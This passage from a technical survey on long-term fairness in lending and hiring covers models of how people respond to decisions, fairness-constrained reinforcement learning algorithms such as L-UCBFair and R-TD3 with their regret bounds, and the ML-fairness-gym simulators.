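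Their remedy is to equalise whatever makes people leave. If people leave because of errors, equal error rates produce equal departure rates, and the mix of users comes to match the mix of newcomers. Demographic parity would likewise be the right rule for a lender whose applicants leave because they are refused. The company has to know why people leave, though. It could also equalise errors by serving the better-served group worse. Robust training is less prone to this problem because it targets high losses, regardless of the gap between groups.

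In simulations with invented groups, the three failing rules left one group with most of the users, sometimes even when the other group had more newcomers. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues also trained classifiers on a census dataset, with groups defined by sex, race or nationality. They had to simulate the departures because the data cover only one point in time.

### Deciding whether to train for a job

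Job applicants often cannot leave the market, but they can decide whether to acquire a skill. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, showed that employers' low opinion of a group can then become self-fulfilling, even if the groups start out identical. In their model, employers choose whom to put in a better job knowing each worker's group and test result, but not whether the worker has trained.

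In a numerical version of one of their examples, 70 per cent of trained workers pass the test and the other 30 per cent get an unclear result. Among untrained workers, 80 per cent fail and 20 per cent get an unclear result. The better job is worth 0.7 to a worker, and workers' training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An employer gains 2 from giving the job to a trained worker and loses 3 from giving it to an untrained one. The employer therefore does best to accept workers with unclear results only from a group in which at least half have trained.

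Suppose employers trust the majority group and accept its unclear results. Training then raises a majority worker's chance of getting the job from 20 to 100 per cent. If the job is worth 0.7, that increase is worth 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, so the 56 per cent of majority workers whose training costs are below 0.56 train. Employers distrust the minority group and reject its unclear results, so training raises a minority worker's chance from 0 to 70 per cent. That increase is worth 0.49, so 49 per cent train. Employers' beliefs about both groups prove correct, because more than half of majority workers train but fewer than half of minority workers do. No single employer can break this pattern, because workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet.

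The government could require employers to give the better job to the same share of each group, when the current rates are about 65 per cent for the majority and 34 per cent for the minority. If the minority makes up less than about 8.6 per cent of workers, the most profitable way to comply is to treat the majority as before and give the job to every minority worker with an unclear result and to about a fifth of those who failed. An untrained minority worker would then have a 37 per cent chance of the job, so training would be worth only 0.44 and the share of the minority that trains would fall from 49 to 44 per cent.

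Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. The minority gets far more of the better jobs, but only while the mandate lasts, and its members are less qualified than before. In another possible outcome, 56 per cent of both groups train, but this is unstable. If minority training falls slightly short, employers have to promote a few workers who failed, which discourages training further.

Coate and Loury also prove that the mandate removes the stereotype under certain conditions. As a rough guide, these hold when the test reveals little about who has trained, or when the average worker finds training a poor investment even with the strongest incentive. Requiring employers to treat equal test results equally would also work, because both groups would then have the same incentive, but the regulator would need to see everything the employer sees. Coate and Loury expect direct rewards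 for workers who advance to be more reliable than pressure on employers.

Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, extend the argument to classifiers that use many features and that a company retrains every round. A person trains if

$$w\,(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}) > C,$$

where $w$ is the value of being accepted, $C$ is the person's cost of training, and TPR and FPR are the shares of qualified and unqualified people in the group that the classifier accepts. The incentive thus depends on how well the classifier distinguishes between the two. If it could do so perfectly in every group, the only outcome in which anyone trains would be the best possible one. If it makes mistakes, a separate classifier for each group can trap a group that starts with few qualified members, just as the separate standards trap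 the minority in the example above. Subsidising the cost of training raises the disadvantaged group's long-run qualification rate in either case.

*Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (2025) models applicants who choose how much effort to make when they perceive bias. It reports that this strategic behaviour amplifies disparities when selection is so strict that only one applicant in ten succeeds.

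### Whether acceptance helps or discourages

Under Coate and Loury's mandate, easier acceptance weakened the incentive to train, but in lending, a loan may help the borrower become more creditworthy. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* allows for both effects. Its model gives each group four probabilities of being qualified in the next round, depending on whether an applicant is qualified now and whether they are accepted. Acceptance raises these probabilities when the "leg-up" effect dominates and lowers them when the "lack of motivation" effect does.

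Suppose acceptance raises an unqualified person's chance of becoming qualified from 20 to 40 per cent, and a qualified person's chance of staying qualified from 70 to 90 per cent. If the bank always accepts 50 per cent of the qualified and 10 per cent of the unqualified, the group's qualification rate settles at 52 per cent. If a fairness rule leads the bank to accept 80 and 30 per cent respectively, the rate settles at 65 per cent. But if acceptance lowers the two chances instead, from 40 to 20 per cent and from 90 to 70 per cent, the same change in policy reduces the long-run rate from 66 to 57 per cent.

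The theorems compare a myopic bank that follows a single-round fairness rule with a myopic bank that follows none. They assume each policy leads to only one equilibrium.

| How the groups differ | Effect of acceptance | Effect of the rule on the long-run gap in qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Only in how people respond to decisions | Leg-up | Demographic parity and equal opportunity do not widen it, and can narrow it |
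| Only in how people respond to decisions | Lack of motivation | Both rules keep it or widen it |
| Only in features: one group's unqualified members have lower scores | Leg-up | Equal opportunity narrows it; demographic parity narrows it or reverses which group is behind |
| In features, but the groups would become equal without a rule | Either | Both rules create a gap |

The third row also requires that good borrowers be profitable enough relative to bad ones. To tell whether a fairness rule will help, a bank therefore needs to know why the groups differ and how people respond to being accepted. It can't learn either from a single year's records.

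In simulations based on American credit scores, where the leg-up effect dominated, demographic parity generally produced more equal repayment rates than equal opportunity did, and equal opportunity widened the gap under some of the assumed responses. In simulations based on criminal-justice records, where the lack-of-motivation effect dominated, the rates never settled in 29 per cent of the 125 sets of responses tested. Both experiments used real starting data but invented responses.

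In other models, how well demographic parity works depends on how groups are assumed to respond to decisions. In *Dynamic fairness* (2019), a group's mean score loses a fixed fraction each round and gains an amount proportional to the group's acceptance rate, so equal acceptance rates bring both groups' means to the same stable point. If the fraction is 30 per cent, a 10-point gap shrinks to 7 points after one round and 4.9 after two. But acceptance always adds to a group's mean score in this model, which excludes the effect that produces a patronising equilibrium. *From Fair Decision Making to Social Equality* (2018) assumes that people respond to their group's selection rates. Under that assumption, demographic parity can break an existing equality or restore equality at a lower level of qualification.

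Drawing the responses at random gives a rough idea of how much the outcome depends on them. One experiment in *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications* (2024) simulated 20 random sets of responses, and in seven of them the gap ended wider than it began. Nobody knows whether real responses resemble random ones, so this is not an estimate of how often regulation fails in practice.

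### Copying others in the group

People may also follow the example of those around them instead of calculating the return on training. In *Unintended Selection*, Raab and Liu derive a rule for this from the assumption that people imitate successful members of their own group. If $q$ is the group's qualification rate, the next round's rate is

$$q' = \frac{qW_1}{qW_1+(1-q)W_0},$$

where $W_1$ and $W_0$ are the average payoffs of its qualified and unqualified members. This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how successful traits spread. Yin and colleagues later tested their reinforcement learners on populations that follow it.

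Suppose a qualified person gets a payoff of 4 if accepted and 2 if rejected, and an unqualified person gets 5 if accepted and 1 if rejected. Qualification therefore helps people whom the bank rejects, but people who are sure of acceptance do better without the effort. Group A starts with $q = 0.3$. If the bank uses a selective rule that accepts 80 per cent of the qualified and 20 per cent of the unqualified, the average payoffs are

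$$W_1 = 0.8(4)+0.2(2) = 3.6, \qquad W_0 = 0.2(5)+0.8(1) = 1.8,$$

and the qualification rate rises to $1.08/(1.08+1.26)$, or about 0.46. If the bank instead accepts 95 per cent of everyone, $W_1$ is 3.9 and $W_0$ is 4.8. The rate falls to $1.17/(1.17+3.36)$, or about 0.26.

The equation also explains how a gap can survive under identical treatment. It implies that the ratio of qualified to unqualified people in a group changes by the factor $W_1/W_0$ each round:

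$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{W_1}{W_0}.$$

This factor is the same for both groups if the bank uses one cut-off for everyone and if qualified people have the same spread of scores in both groups, and unqualified people do too. Suppose 60 per cent of group B is qualified at the start. The selective rule doubles each group's ratio of qualified to unqualified people, so A goes from 3:7 to 6:7 and B from 3:2 to 6:2, which raises the qualified shares to 46 and 75 per cent. Another round raises them to 63 and 86 per cent. The population now looks safer, so the bank relaxes its cut-off. If it accepts 90 per cent of the qualified and 70 per cent of the unqualified, both payoffs are 3.8 and neither group changes further. A gap of 23 points remains, even though the bank has satisfied equalized odds in every round.

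In Coate and Loury's model, a shared standard would remove the gap because workers respond only to their current incentives. When people imitate others in their group, their choices also depend on how many members are already qualified. The effects of past disadvantage therefore persist after the bank stops treating the groups differently.

Demographic parity does not reliably solve this problem, and Raab and Liu find that it can lead to a patronising equilibrium. With the payoffs above, A stops improving once the bank accepts nearly all of A's qualified members and about three-quarters of A's unqualified members. Separate cut-offs close the gap in their model, and so does feedback control, in which the bank keeps adjusting its policy in response to the gap.

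This seems to contradict Liu, Wilson and colleagues' warning about separate classifiers. The difference comes largely from what a qualification is worth to someone who is rejected. In the example, a rejected person gets 2 with a qualification and 1 without it, so even a group that the bank almost always refuses becomes more qualified, and the bank eventually relaxes its cut-off. In the investment models, training is wasted without an acceptance, so a group facing a very strict rule may never start training. A general education probably fits the example better than a licence for a single occupation does.

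Because qualification rates keep changing, a fixed rule can also stop meeting a fairness criterion it once met. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) studies a rule that initially meets demographic parity as the population changes according to the replicator equation. If the rule accepts 80 per cent of the qualified and 20 per cent of the unqualified, each 10-point change in a group's qualification rate changes its acceptance rate by 6 points.

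### How far people behave as the models assume

Laboratory experiments only partly support the investment models. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007), the outcome in which the mandate removes the stereotype appeared easily. The patronising equilibrium did not appear as expected, because participants invested more than the theory predicted. The researchers attribute this to a certainty effect, in which people give extra weight to a guaranteed result. In the example above, training guarantees the better job under the mandate, so workers who value certainty might pay for it even if the expected gain alone would not justify it.

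Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, first induced firms in an experiment to discriminate against one group of workers, then subsidised hiring from that group. Subsidies of different sizes and durations had nearly the same effect and practically eliminated the discrimination. This result is also relevant to the mandate studied by Coate and Loury, who show that it affects employers like a subsidy for minority hires combined with a tax on majority hires. The experiments make the patronising equilibrium look less likely than the theory alone suggests, although a laboratory game poorly represents years of schooling.

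Imitation is plausible where people learn about careers from relatives and neighbours, but the replicator equation also requires them to copy only members of their own group. Raab and Liu call this isolation their most tenuous assumption. If people in group A also copied successful people in group B, the ratio between the groups would no longer stay fixed, and the gap would tend to close.

The support for helping people qualify is stronger. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* cites research on group lending, where training and leadership among borrowers improved repayment. Liu, Wilson and colleagues cite economic studies in which families benefited from moving to neighbourhoods with better schools and surroundings. In the first paper's model, raising any of the four probabilities of being qualified always raises a group's long-run qualification rate. But *Structural Interventions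 and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) notes that this result does not show how such an intervention might make the groups more equal. It also notes that most earlier models hold people's background conditions fixed and change only the approval rates.

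## Reinforcement learning with a fairness constraint on an unknown population

A reinforcement learning algorithm could learn how people respond to a bank's decisions by trying different selection rules and measuring how the population changes. Its mistakes would harm the people it learns from, so its designers have to decide how fair it must be while it is still learning.

### When every decision must be fair

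Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that has to be fair in every round. Their rule concerns actions, such as recruiting from one pool of applicants or another. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the long-term discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. If $a$ is at least as good as $a'$, the learner must choose it at least as often:

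$$Q^*(s,a) \ge Q^*(s,a') \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(a \mid s) \ge \Pr(a' \mid s).$$

A firm that already knows these values loses nothing, because there is always an optimal policy that obeys the rule. The losses come from learning, because the firm has to choose two actions equally often as long as they might be equally good.

Jabbari and colleagues use a chain of states to show how slow learning can be under the fairness constraint. In each state, the firm can move one step forward or go back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1. Until the firm has reached the end, it can't tell whether moving forward is better than going back, so the constraint requires it to choose each with equal probability. With 20 states, it needs 19 forward moves in a row to reach the end. This takes about a million moves on average, whereas a firm without the constraint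 could do it in 19, and each additional state roughly doubles the average.

The learning time still grows exponentially with the number of states if the rule tolerates small differences in the probabilities. Another relaxation lets the learner favour an action that is worse than another by up to some amount $\alpha$. Jabbari and colleagues give an algorithm, Fair-E³, that meets this weaker rule in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of states. Their bound on that time still contains the factor $k^{1/(1-\gamma)}$, where $k$ is the number of actions and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With two actions, the factor is about 1,000 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and about a million at $\gamma = 0.95$. They prove that an exponential dependence on $1/(1-\gamma)$ is unavoidable.

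They defend the strict approach by arguing that forgiving unfairness during learning "may badly mistreat the training population", especially if the learning never ends. They leave open whether a looser rule could speed up learning and still forbid discrimination.

The fairness rule requires a firm to rank pools of applicants by their long-term value to the firm, but not to treat groups equally. It therefore allows the firm to favour one group indefinitely if recruiting from the other is less profitable, even if the difference comes from past disadvantage.

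### A floor on total fairness

Yin and colleagues limit the total disparity over many rounds, so a learner may be unfair in some of them. Their constraint also concerns gaps between groups, so it can conflict with the bank's interest even if the bank knows everything about the population.

In each round, or step, the learner receives a reward $r$, equal to one minus its loss, and a fairness score $g$, equal to one minus the disparity. Both lie between 0 and 1. If $V_r^\pi$ and $V_g^\pi$ are the expected totals over $H$ steps under policy $\pi$, the problem is

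$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_g^\pi \ge \tilde{c}.$$

This floor is equivalent to the earlier limit $C$ on total disparity, with $C = H - \tilde c$. Over 100 steps, a floor of 95 limits total disparity to 5.

A learner that starts out ignorant of the dynamics cannot guarantee that it will meet the floor, so Yin and colleagues measure how far it falls short. The learner runs for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each and uses policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$. Its regret and distortion are

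$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V_r^{\pi^*} - V_r^{\pi_k}\right), \qquad \text{Distortion}(K) = \max\left[0,\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\tilde c - V_g^{\pi_k}\right)\right],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy that meets the floor.

Both measures are necessary because, as Gajane and colleagues point out, a learner can have the lowest possible regret and still be unacceptably unfair. Suppose the best fair policy earns 60 per episode and the fairness floor is 95. A learner that earns 65 and reaches a fairness total of 90 in each of ten episodes has a regret of −50 and a distortion of 50.

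### How L-UCBFair learns

Yin and colleagues' main algorithm, L-UCBFair, extends an existing method that combines least-squares estimates with optimism about untried actions. In a lending problem, its action is a pair of cut-offs, one for each group. It also needs a feature map $\phi(s,a)$, which turns a state and a pair of cut-offs into a list of $d$ numbers. Each episode has five stages:

1. The learner estimates the value of each action, working backwards from the last step. It uses least squares to fit a linear formula $w^\top\phi(s,a)$ that predicts the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the state that followed, based on all earlier episodes. It fits a second formula in the same way for fairness.
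2. It adds a bonus, $\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top \Lambda^{-1}\phi}$, to both estimates. The matrix $\Lambda$ summarises the features of past decisions, so the bonus is large for decisions unlike any the learner has made. With a single feature that always equals 1, the bonus after $n$ observations is $\beta/\sqrt{n+1}$, which is half of $\beta$ after 3 observations and a tenth after 99.
3. There are infinitely many pairs of cut-offs, so the learner divides them into $M$ regions. Each region has a central point and contains the pairs that are closer to it than to any other central point. The learner estimates values only at the central points.
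4. At each step, it picks a region with probability proportional to $\exp(\alpha(Q_r + \nu Q_g))$, where $Q_r$ and $Q_g$ are the two estimates and $\nu$ is the current price of unfairness. This is a softmax choice. With $\alpha = 1$, a region that scores one point higher is 2.7 times as likely. The learner then draws a pair of cut-offs uniformly from within the region.
5. At the end of the episode, it adjusts the price by

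$$\nu \leftarrow \nu + \eta\,(\tilde c - \hat V_g),$$

where $\hat V_g$ is its estimate of the fairness total and $\eta$ is the step size. It keeps $\nu$ between 0 and a cap $\mathcal V$.

The fairness weight starts at zero, so fairness doesn't affect the learner's policy in the first episode. With 2,000 episodes of 100 steps and a cap of 20 on the weight, Yin and colleagues' formula gives a step size of about 0.0045. If the fairness estimate stays 5 points below the floor, the weight takes 45 episodes to reach 1.

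The bonus makes the learner's estimates of both fairness and reward optimistic, so it will try an untested rule that may turn out to be fair. The update to the fairness penalty uses the same optimistic estimate instead of the measured disparity, so the penalty can rise later than it should.

### What the theorem guarantees and assumes

Yin and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-p$,

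$$\text{Regret}(K) \le \left(b\zeta H^2\sqrt{d^3} + (\mathcal V+1)H\right)\sqrt{K}, \qquad \text{Distortion}(K) \le \frac{b\,\zeta\,(1+\mathcal V)\,H^2\sqrt{d^3}}{\mathcal V}\,\sqrt{K}.$$

Here $b$ is an unspecified constant and $\zeta$ is a logarithmic factor that depends on $M$, $d$, $H$, $K$ and $p$. Both bounds grow with the square root of the number of episodes, so quadrupling the episodes halves the bound on the average shortfall per episode. Earlier algorithms achieved this rate only for a finite set of actions.

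The theorem depends on the following assumptions:

- The population is a fully observed MDP whose dynamics do not change over time.
- At least one policy beats the floor by some margin $\gamma > 0$, a requirement known as Slater's condition. The margin sets the cap, $\mathcal V = H/\gamma$, so the designer needs to know it. The theorem also assumes that the ideal price of unfairness lies below this cap.
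- With the chosen features, the reward, the fairness score and the probability of each next state are all linear in $\phi(s,a)$. This makes the problem a linear MDP.
- A small change in the cut-offs changes the features by at most $\rho$ times as much.
- No pair of cut-offs is further than $1/(2\rho(1+\mathcal V)KH\sqrt d)$ from the centre of its region.

Slater's condition is easy to meet when disparity is measured by approval rates. A bank that approves everyone satisfies demographic parity whatever the dynamics are, so it scores 100 out of 100 and clears a floor of 95 by a margin of 5. The condition is harder to meet for qualification rates, because closing a large initial gap between groups takes time, and there may be no policy that reaches the floor within the episode.

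Linearity is a strong assumption because the state is a whole distribution of people. Yin and colleagues say it is well justified in continuous time with infinitely many features, but a working algorithm can use only a limited number.

The theorem requires regions too small to be practical. With 2,000 episodes of 100 steps, 64 features, and $\rho$ and $\mathcal V$ both set to 1, each pair of cut-offs must be within about 0.00000016 of its region's centre, on a scale from 0 to 1. Covering all the pairs would take more than 13 trillion regions. The bound hardly changes with the number of regions, but the algorithm evaluates every region at every step. A practical run has to use much coarser regions, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

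### How long it takes for the bound to mean anything

A learner's fairness total can fall short by at most $H$ in each episode, so its distortion can never exceed $HK$. The bound is informative only once it is below that figure. With all the constants set to 1, this requires

$$H^2\sqrt{d^3}\,\sqrt{K} < HK, \quad \text{or} \quad K > H^2 d^3.$$

Yin and colleagues' synthetic experiments use 100 steps per episode and a feature network with 64 outputs, so the threshold is $100^2 \times 64^3$, or about 2.6 billion episodes. A bank that changed its cut-offs every day would need more than 700 million years to complete them. Yin and colleagues report training L-UCBFair for 2,000 iterations, which is at most 2,000 episodes. After 2,000 episodes, the bound is more than 1,000 times the worst possible result.

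Setting the constants to 1 also understates them, since $\zeta$ alone would be above 30 after 2.6 billion episodes. The regret bound has the same problem.

Learners often do much better than bounds of this type guarantee. The theorem shows that L-UCBFair eventually approaches the best fair policy if the assumptions hold. In the experiments, its average loss and disparity both fell over the 2,000 iterations, which is consistent with the theorem. But the bound guarantees nothing for a run of that length, so the case for using L-UCBFair depends on the simulations.

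### A fairness weight that grows with time

Because real problems often violate the linear assumption, Yin and colleagues also test a more flexible learner, R-TD3. It adapts TD3, a standard deep reinforcement learning method that trains neural networks to choose actions and to estimate their value. R-TD3 minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=1}^{H}\left(\left(1-\frac{\tau}{H}\right)L(s_\tau,a_\tau) + \frac{\tau}{H}\,D(s_\tau,a_\tau)\right)\right],$$

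where $L$ is the loss and $D$ the disparity at step $\tau$. In an episode of 150 steps, loss counts nine times as much as disparity at step 15. They count equally at step 75, and only disparity counts at step 150. A disparity of 0.2 therefore adds 0.02 to the objective at step 15 and 0.18 at step 135.

Strict fairness in every round can lead to a bad equilibrium, so R-TD3 gives the learner time to change the population before fairness becomes important. However, it sets no minimum level of fairness, and its fairness weight follows a fixed timetable regardless of how unfair the learner has been. The timetable also needs an end date, which a bank that plans to keep lending doesn't have. Even if it had one, the bank would not want to disregard its losses as that date approached.

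### Experiments on two simulated populations

Yin and colleagues tested both learners on simulated populations of two groups whose members imitate successful peers according to the replicator equation. The payoffs made qualification less worthwhile when approval was easy to get. In the synthetic population, scores had the same distribution in both groups, averaging +1 for qualified people and −1 for unqualified people.

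The second population was based on Adult, an American census dataset. The researchers defined the groups by sex and counted people as qualified if their income was above $50,000. At every step, they reweighted the records to match the current qualification rates and fitted a model that condensed each person's features into one score. The relation between features and income therefore came from real data, but the researchers invented the way people responded to decisions.

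The four baselines considered only the current round. One minimised the average loss, and another minimised the loss of the worse-served group, which is related to robust training. The other two each combined one of these objectives with a penalty for the current disparity, weighting the objective and the penalty equally.

In the main experiments, the reward was the share of the population that the learner correctly approved. An example with the payoffs used earlier for the replicator equation shows why a patient learner can do better. Half of each group is qualified at the start. One bank approves everyone, and another approves 80 per cent of qualified and 20 per cent of unqualified people.

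| Round | Qualified, if the bank approves everyone | Correct approvals | Qualified, under the selective rule | Correct approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 44% | 44% | 67% | 53% |
| 3 | 39% | 39% | 80% | 64% |
| 10 | 12% | 12% | 99.8% | 80% |

The selective bank gives up 10 points in the first round, but its running total is ahead by the third. Both banks treat the two groups identically throughout, so a limit on disparity in any single round would not have favoured the better policy.

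The learners found policies of this kind. In the synthetic population, the baselines with a fairness penalty drove both groups towards low qualification rates, whether the penalty was for demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds. L-UCBFair and R-TD3 raised both groups' rates instead. On the Adult population, Yin and colleagues started every method from the same 16 combinations of qualification rates and ran it for 150 steps under demographic parity. The baselines produced unequal qualification rates and higher losses in the long run, while both learners raised the two rates and had lower average losses. This reduced L-UCBFair's short-term reward by up to roughly 0.1 compared with a myopic policy without a fairness constraint.

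The learners could also optimize directly for equal qualification rates, which the myopic baselines cannot do. Both brought the groups to similar, high rates. R-TD3 had the lower loss, though it trained for 200,000 steps.

### How much the choice of reward matters

These comparisons favour the learners because the main reward ignores bad loans. A myopic bank that counts only correct approvals has no reason to refuse anyone, and approving everyone also satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. In these populations, however, approving everyone discourages people from becoming qualified. A real bank loses money on defaults, so it would not lend this way.

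The myopic baseline with a fairness penalty also performed worse than it should have. On the Adult population, it violated demographic parity more and more over time, even though approving everyone would have maximised its reward and removed the disparity in every round. Yin and colleagues optimised the baselines with simple gradient descent, which may have missed this solution. A better-optimised baseline would probably still have lowered qualification rates, but it would not have shown the growing disparity.

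The learners were not always fairer in individual rounds. On the Adult maps for demographic parity, the scale for disparity in a single round runs to 0.07 for this baseline, 0.17 for L-UCBFair and 0.81 for R-TD3. The last figure exceeds 0.5, the maximum under the stated formula, so the scales may not be comparable. But they suggest that the learners allowed large gaps in approval rates in some states.

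Yin and colleagues also tried a more realistic reward, which gives 0.8 points for each correct refusal and 1 point for each correct approval. They report results for R-TD3 but not for L-UCBFair. R-TD3 generally brought the groups closer to full qualification than the baselines did in the synthetic population, but it had no clear advantage in the Adult population. Yin and colleagues call this a negative result and say that such failures are a risk in real deployments.

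To measure the effect of the fairness term, the paper compares R-TD3 with TD3 trained on loss alone, using the same reward and data. R-TD3 reduced the accumulated disparity by moving the population towards equal qualification rates, but it accumulated more loss. The paper presents these results as maps covering many starting states and gives no average, so it is unclear how much loss R-TD3 adds for each unit of disparity it removes.

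### One population that never restarts

Yin and colleagues do not use L-UCBFair fully online, where a system learns only from live decisions. To obtain the features, they first trained a neural network on 100,000 samples gathered under a random policy. For a bank, each sample would be a round in which it set its cut-offs at random for the whole population. At one round a day, this would take 274 years. The distortion measure covers only the period after L-UCBFair begins, so it leaves out any unfairness during the earlier random stage. Valdrighi and colleagues observe that existing reinforcement learning methods for long-term fairness need either known dynamics or the freedom to explore at random.

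The network also learned to predict only the reward and the fairness score, so nothing in its training made the population's next state linear in the features. Yin and colleagues assume that it is, and acknowledge that this is a stronger assumption than the one in their theorem. The learner also sees how many people in each group are qualified, including those it refused. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* criticises earlier methods in general for assuming that labels for refused people are available.

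The second departure is that every training episode starts with a newly drawn population, whereas a bank has only one. If the learner reduces a group's qualification rate to 5 per cent, that reduction does not carry over to the next episode.

The theorem allows any starting state, so a bank could treat each decade as an episode that begins where the last one ended. But regret compares the learner with the best policy from that episode's starting state. If bad lending in the first decade leaves only a tenth of a group qualified, even the best policy may achieve little in the second, and the learner's regret would then be small. The floor may also be impossible to meet from that state. And because the learner plans only to the end of the current episode, it does not account for how its decisions affect the population in the next one.

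Later algorithms learn from a single continuing run. In *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) measure regret against the best long-run average reward that satisfies the constraint. They prove that regret and total constraint violation over $T$ steps grow no faster than $T^{2/3}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The previous best rate was $T^{3/4}$, from Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2023) in *Achieving Sub-linear Regret in Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDP*. For a million steps, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $T^{3/4}$ is about 32,000.

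Yu and colleagues still need known linear features and a known margin, and they assume finitely many states and actions. They also require the process to be "weakly communicating", which means it must be possible to get from any state to any other, except for states that the population leaves permanently under every policy. This rules out permanent damage, such as a group that has stopped applying for good or, in the replicator model, a group that has no qualified members left to imitate.

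*Regret Analysis of Unichain Average Reward Constrained MDPs* (2026) allows more general policies and improves the rate to $\sqrt T$, but it assumes a unichain process, in which the long-run result of a policy does not depend on where the population started. This stricter assumption excludes some of the cases that motivate long-term fairness, such as the lasting 23-point gap in the earlier replicator example.

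### Episodes that cancel each other out

Distortion is the sum of the shortfalls across episodes, or zero if that sum is negative, so a surplus in one episode can cancel a shortfall in another. Suppose the floor is 95 and a learner's fairness totals in three episodes are 90, 97 and 99. The shortfalls are 5, −2 and −4, which add up to −1, so the distortion is zero. The people whom the learner treated unfairly in the first episode may not benefit from the later surpluses. Surpluses can also cancel shortfalls within an episode, because the floor applies to the total over all $H$ steps.

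Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, show that this is a practical problem. Algorithms that adjust a multiplier tend to oscillate between breaking the constraint and overcorrecting, so a learner that violates the constraint in every second episode can have a total violation of zero. They count only the positive shortfalls, which gives 5 in the example above. Their algorithm dampens the oscillation by shrinking the multiplier slightly at each update and by favouring policies that keep some randomness. They prove that violations under this stricter measure grow more slowly than the number of episodes, but only for problems with finitely many states and actions.

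Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2024), in *Towards Achieving Sub-linear Regret and Hard Constraint Violation in Model-free RL*, obtain such a guarantee with linear features, at the same rate as L-UCBFair. Their learner searches for the right multiplier within each episode instead of adjusting it afterwards. But according to Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, the computation this requires grows as $K^H$, where $K$ is the number of episodes and $H$ is the number of steps in each, and $K^H$ has 331 digits for 2,000 episodes of 100 steps.

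Kitamura and colleagues' own algorithm is efficient and, with high probability, satisfies the constraint in every episode. It starts with a policy that is known to meet the limit with room to spare. It then uses optimistic estimates of reward but pessimistic estimates of the constraint, so it tries a new policy only if a cautious estimate satisfies the limit. L-UCBFair instead adds a bonus to its fairness estimate, making that estimate optimistic.

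Under demographic parity, a bank can start with a safe policy of approving applicants at random, at the same rate in each group. This policy would be expensive, but the number of episodes in which the algorithm needs it grows only with the logarithm of $K$. Under qualification-rate parity, the bank would have to know the dynamics to find a safe policy.

The guarantee on reward is much weaker. With the same 100 steps and 64 features, and all constants set to 1, the regret bound becomes informative only after about $10^{21}$ episodes. A fairness guarantee that holds from the start is still more useful to the people affected than one that takes billions of episodes to become informative, but the immediate guarantee requires linear features, a finite set of actions and a fresh start in each episode.

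The learner may still offset early gaps against later ones within an episode. Kitamura and colleagues argue that limiting every step can be overly cautious, because a drone can use a lot of power for a while as long as its battery does not run out. The comparison works less well for lending, because a person refused a loan in year one may not be the person who gets one in year eight, whereas a drone's energy use all draws on the same battery.

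### Testing on real people

Yin and colleagues state that nobody can truly validate such methods without deploying them on actual populations, which "may be practically and ethically fraught". They add that it may be difficult to justify unfairness or lower utility to the people affected, especially when the guarantees depend on assumptions that may not hold. If a learner treats a group worse now for the sake of a better equilibrium, the group has to rely on a prediction by a system that is still learning how the group behaves.

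An experiment would also be hard to design. If people imitate their neighbours, a bank can't test a policy by randomly assigning individuals to it, because each person's response depends on how the bank treats everyone else. The bank would have to assign whole towns to policies and follow them for years. Training R-TD3 in those towns would be too slow, since its 200,000 steps would take more than 16,000 years at one round a month.

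In practice, a bank would have to do most of the training in a simulator and then deploy the finished policy. The policy would depend on the simulator's assumptions about how people respond to decisions, and those responses are the unknown dynamics the learner was supposed to discover.

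## Competing long-term objectives tested in shared simulators

If a bank has to train its policy in a simulator, other researchers should be able to test rival methods in the same one. In 2020 a team at Google released ML-fairness-gym, a set of simulators for this purpose, alongside a paper by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, *Fairness Is Not Static*. As Srinivasan (2020) explains in *ML-fairness-gym*, an agent such as a bank makes a decision at each step, the simulated environment changes in response, and separate metrics are calculated from the whole history. According to ML-fairness-gym's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the metrics can use facts that the agent never sees, such as whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

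### Lending, inspections and college admissions

The lending simulator runs Liu and colleagues' one-round model for many steps. One simulated bank maximises expected profit, and another does the same but must meet equal opportunity at every step. The second bank sometimes set a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group, and the gap in average credit between the groups grew wider than under the first bank. But the disadvantaged group also received significantly more loans. Srinivasan concludes that either bank could count as better for the group, depending on whether welfare means credit scores or access to loans.

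In the second simulator, attention allocation, an agent sends a limited number of inspectors to several sites. It extends the policing models of Ensign and colleagues and Elzayn and colleagues by adding deterrence. The number of incidents at site $k$ is random with average $R_k$, and the $a_k$ inspectors sent there discover at most $a_k$ of them. If the agent sends nobody to the site, $R_k$ rises by a constant $d$, and otherwise it falls by $d \times a_k$.

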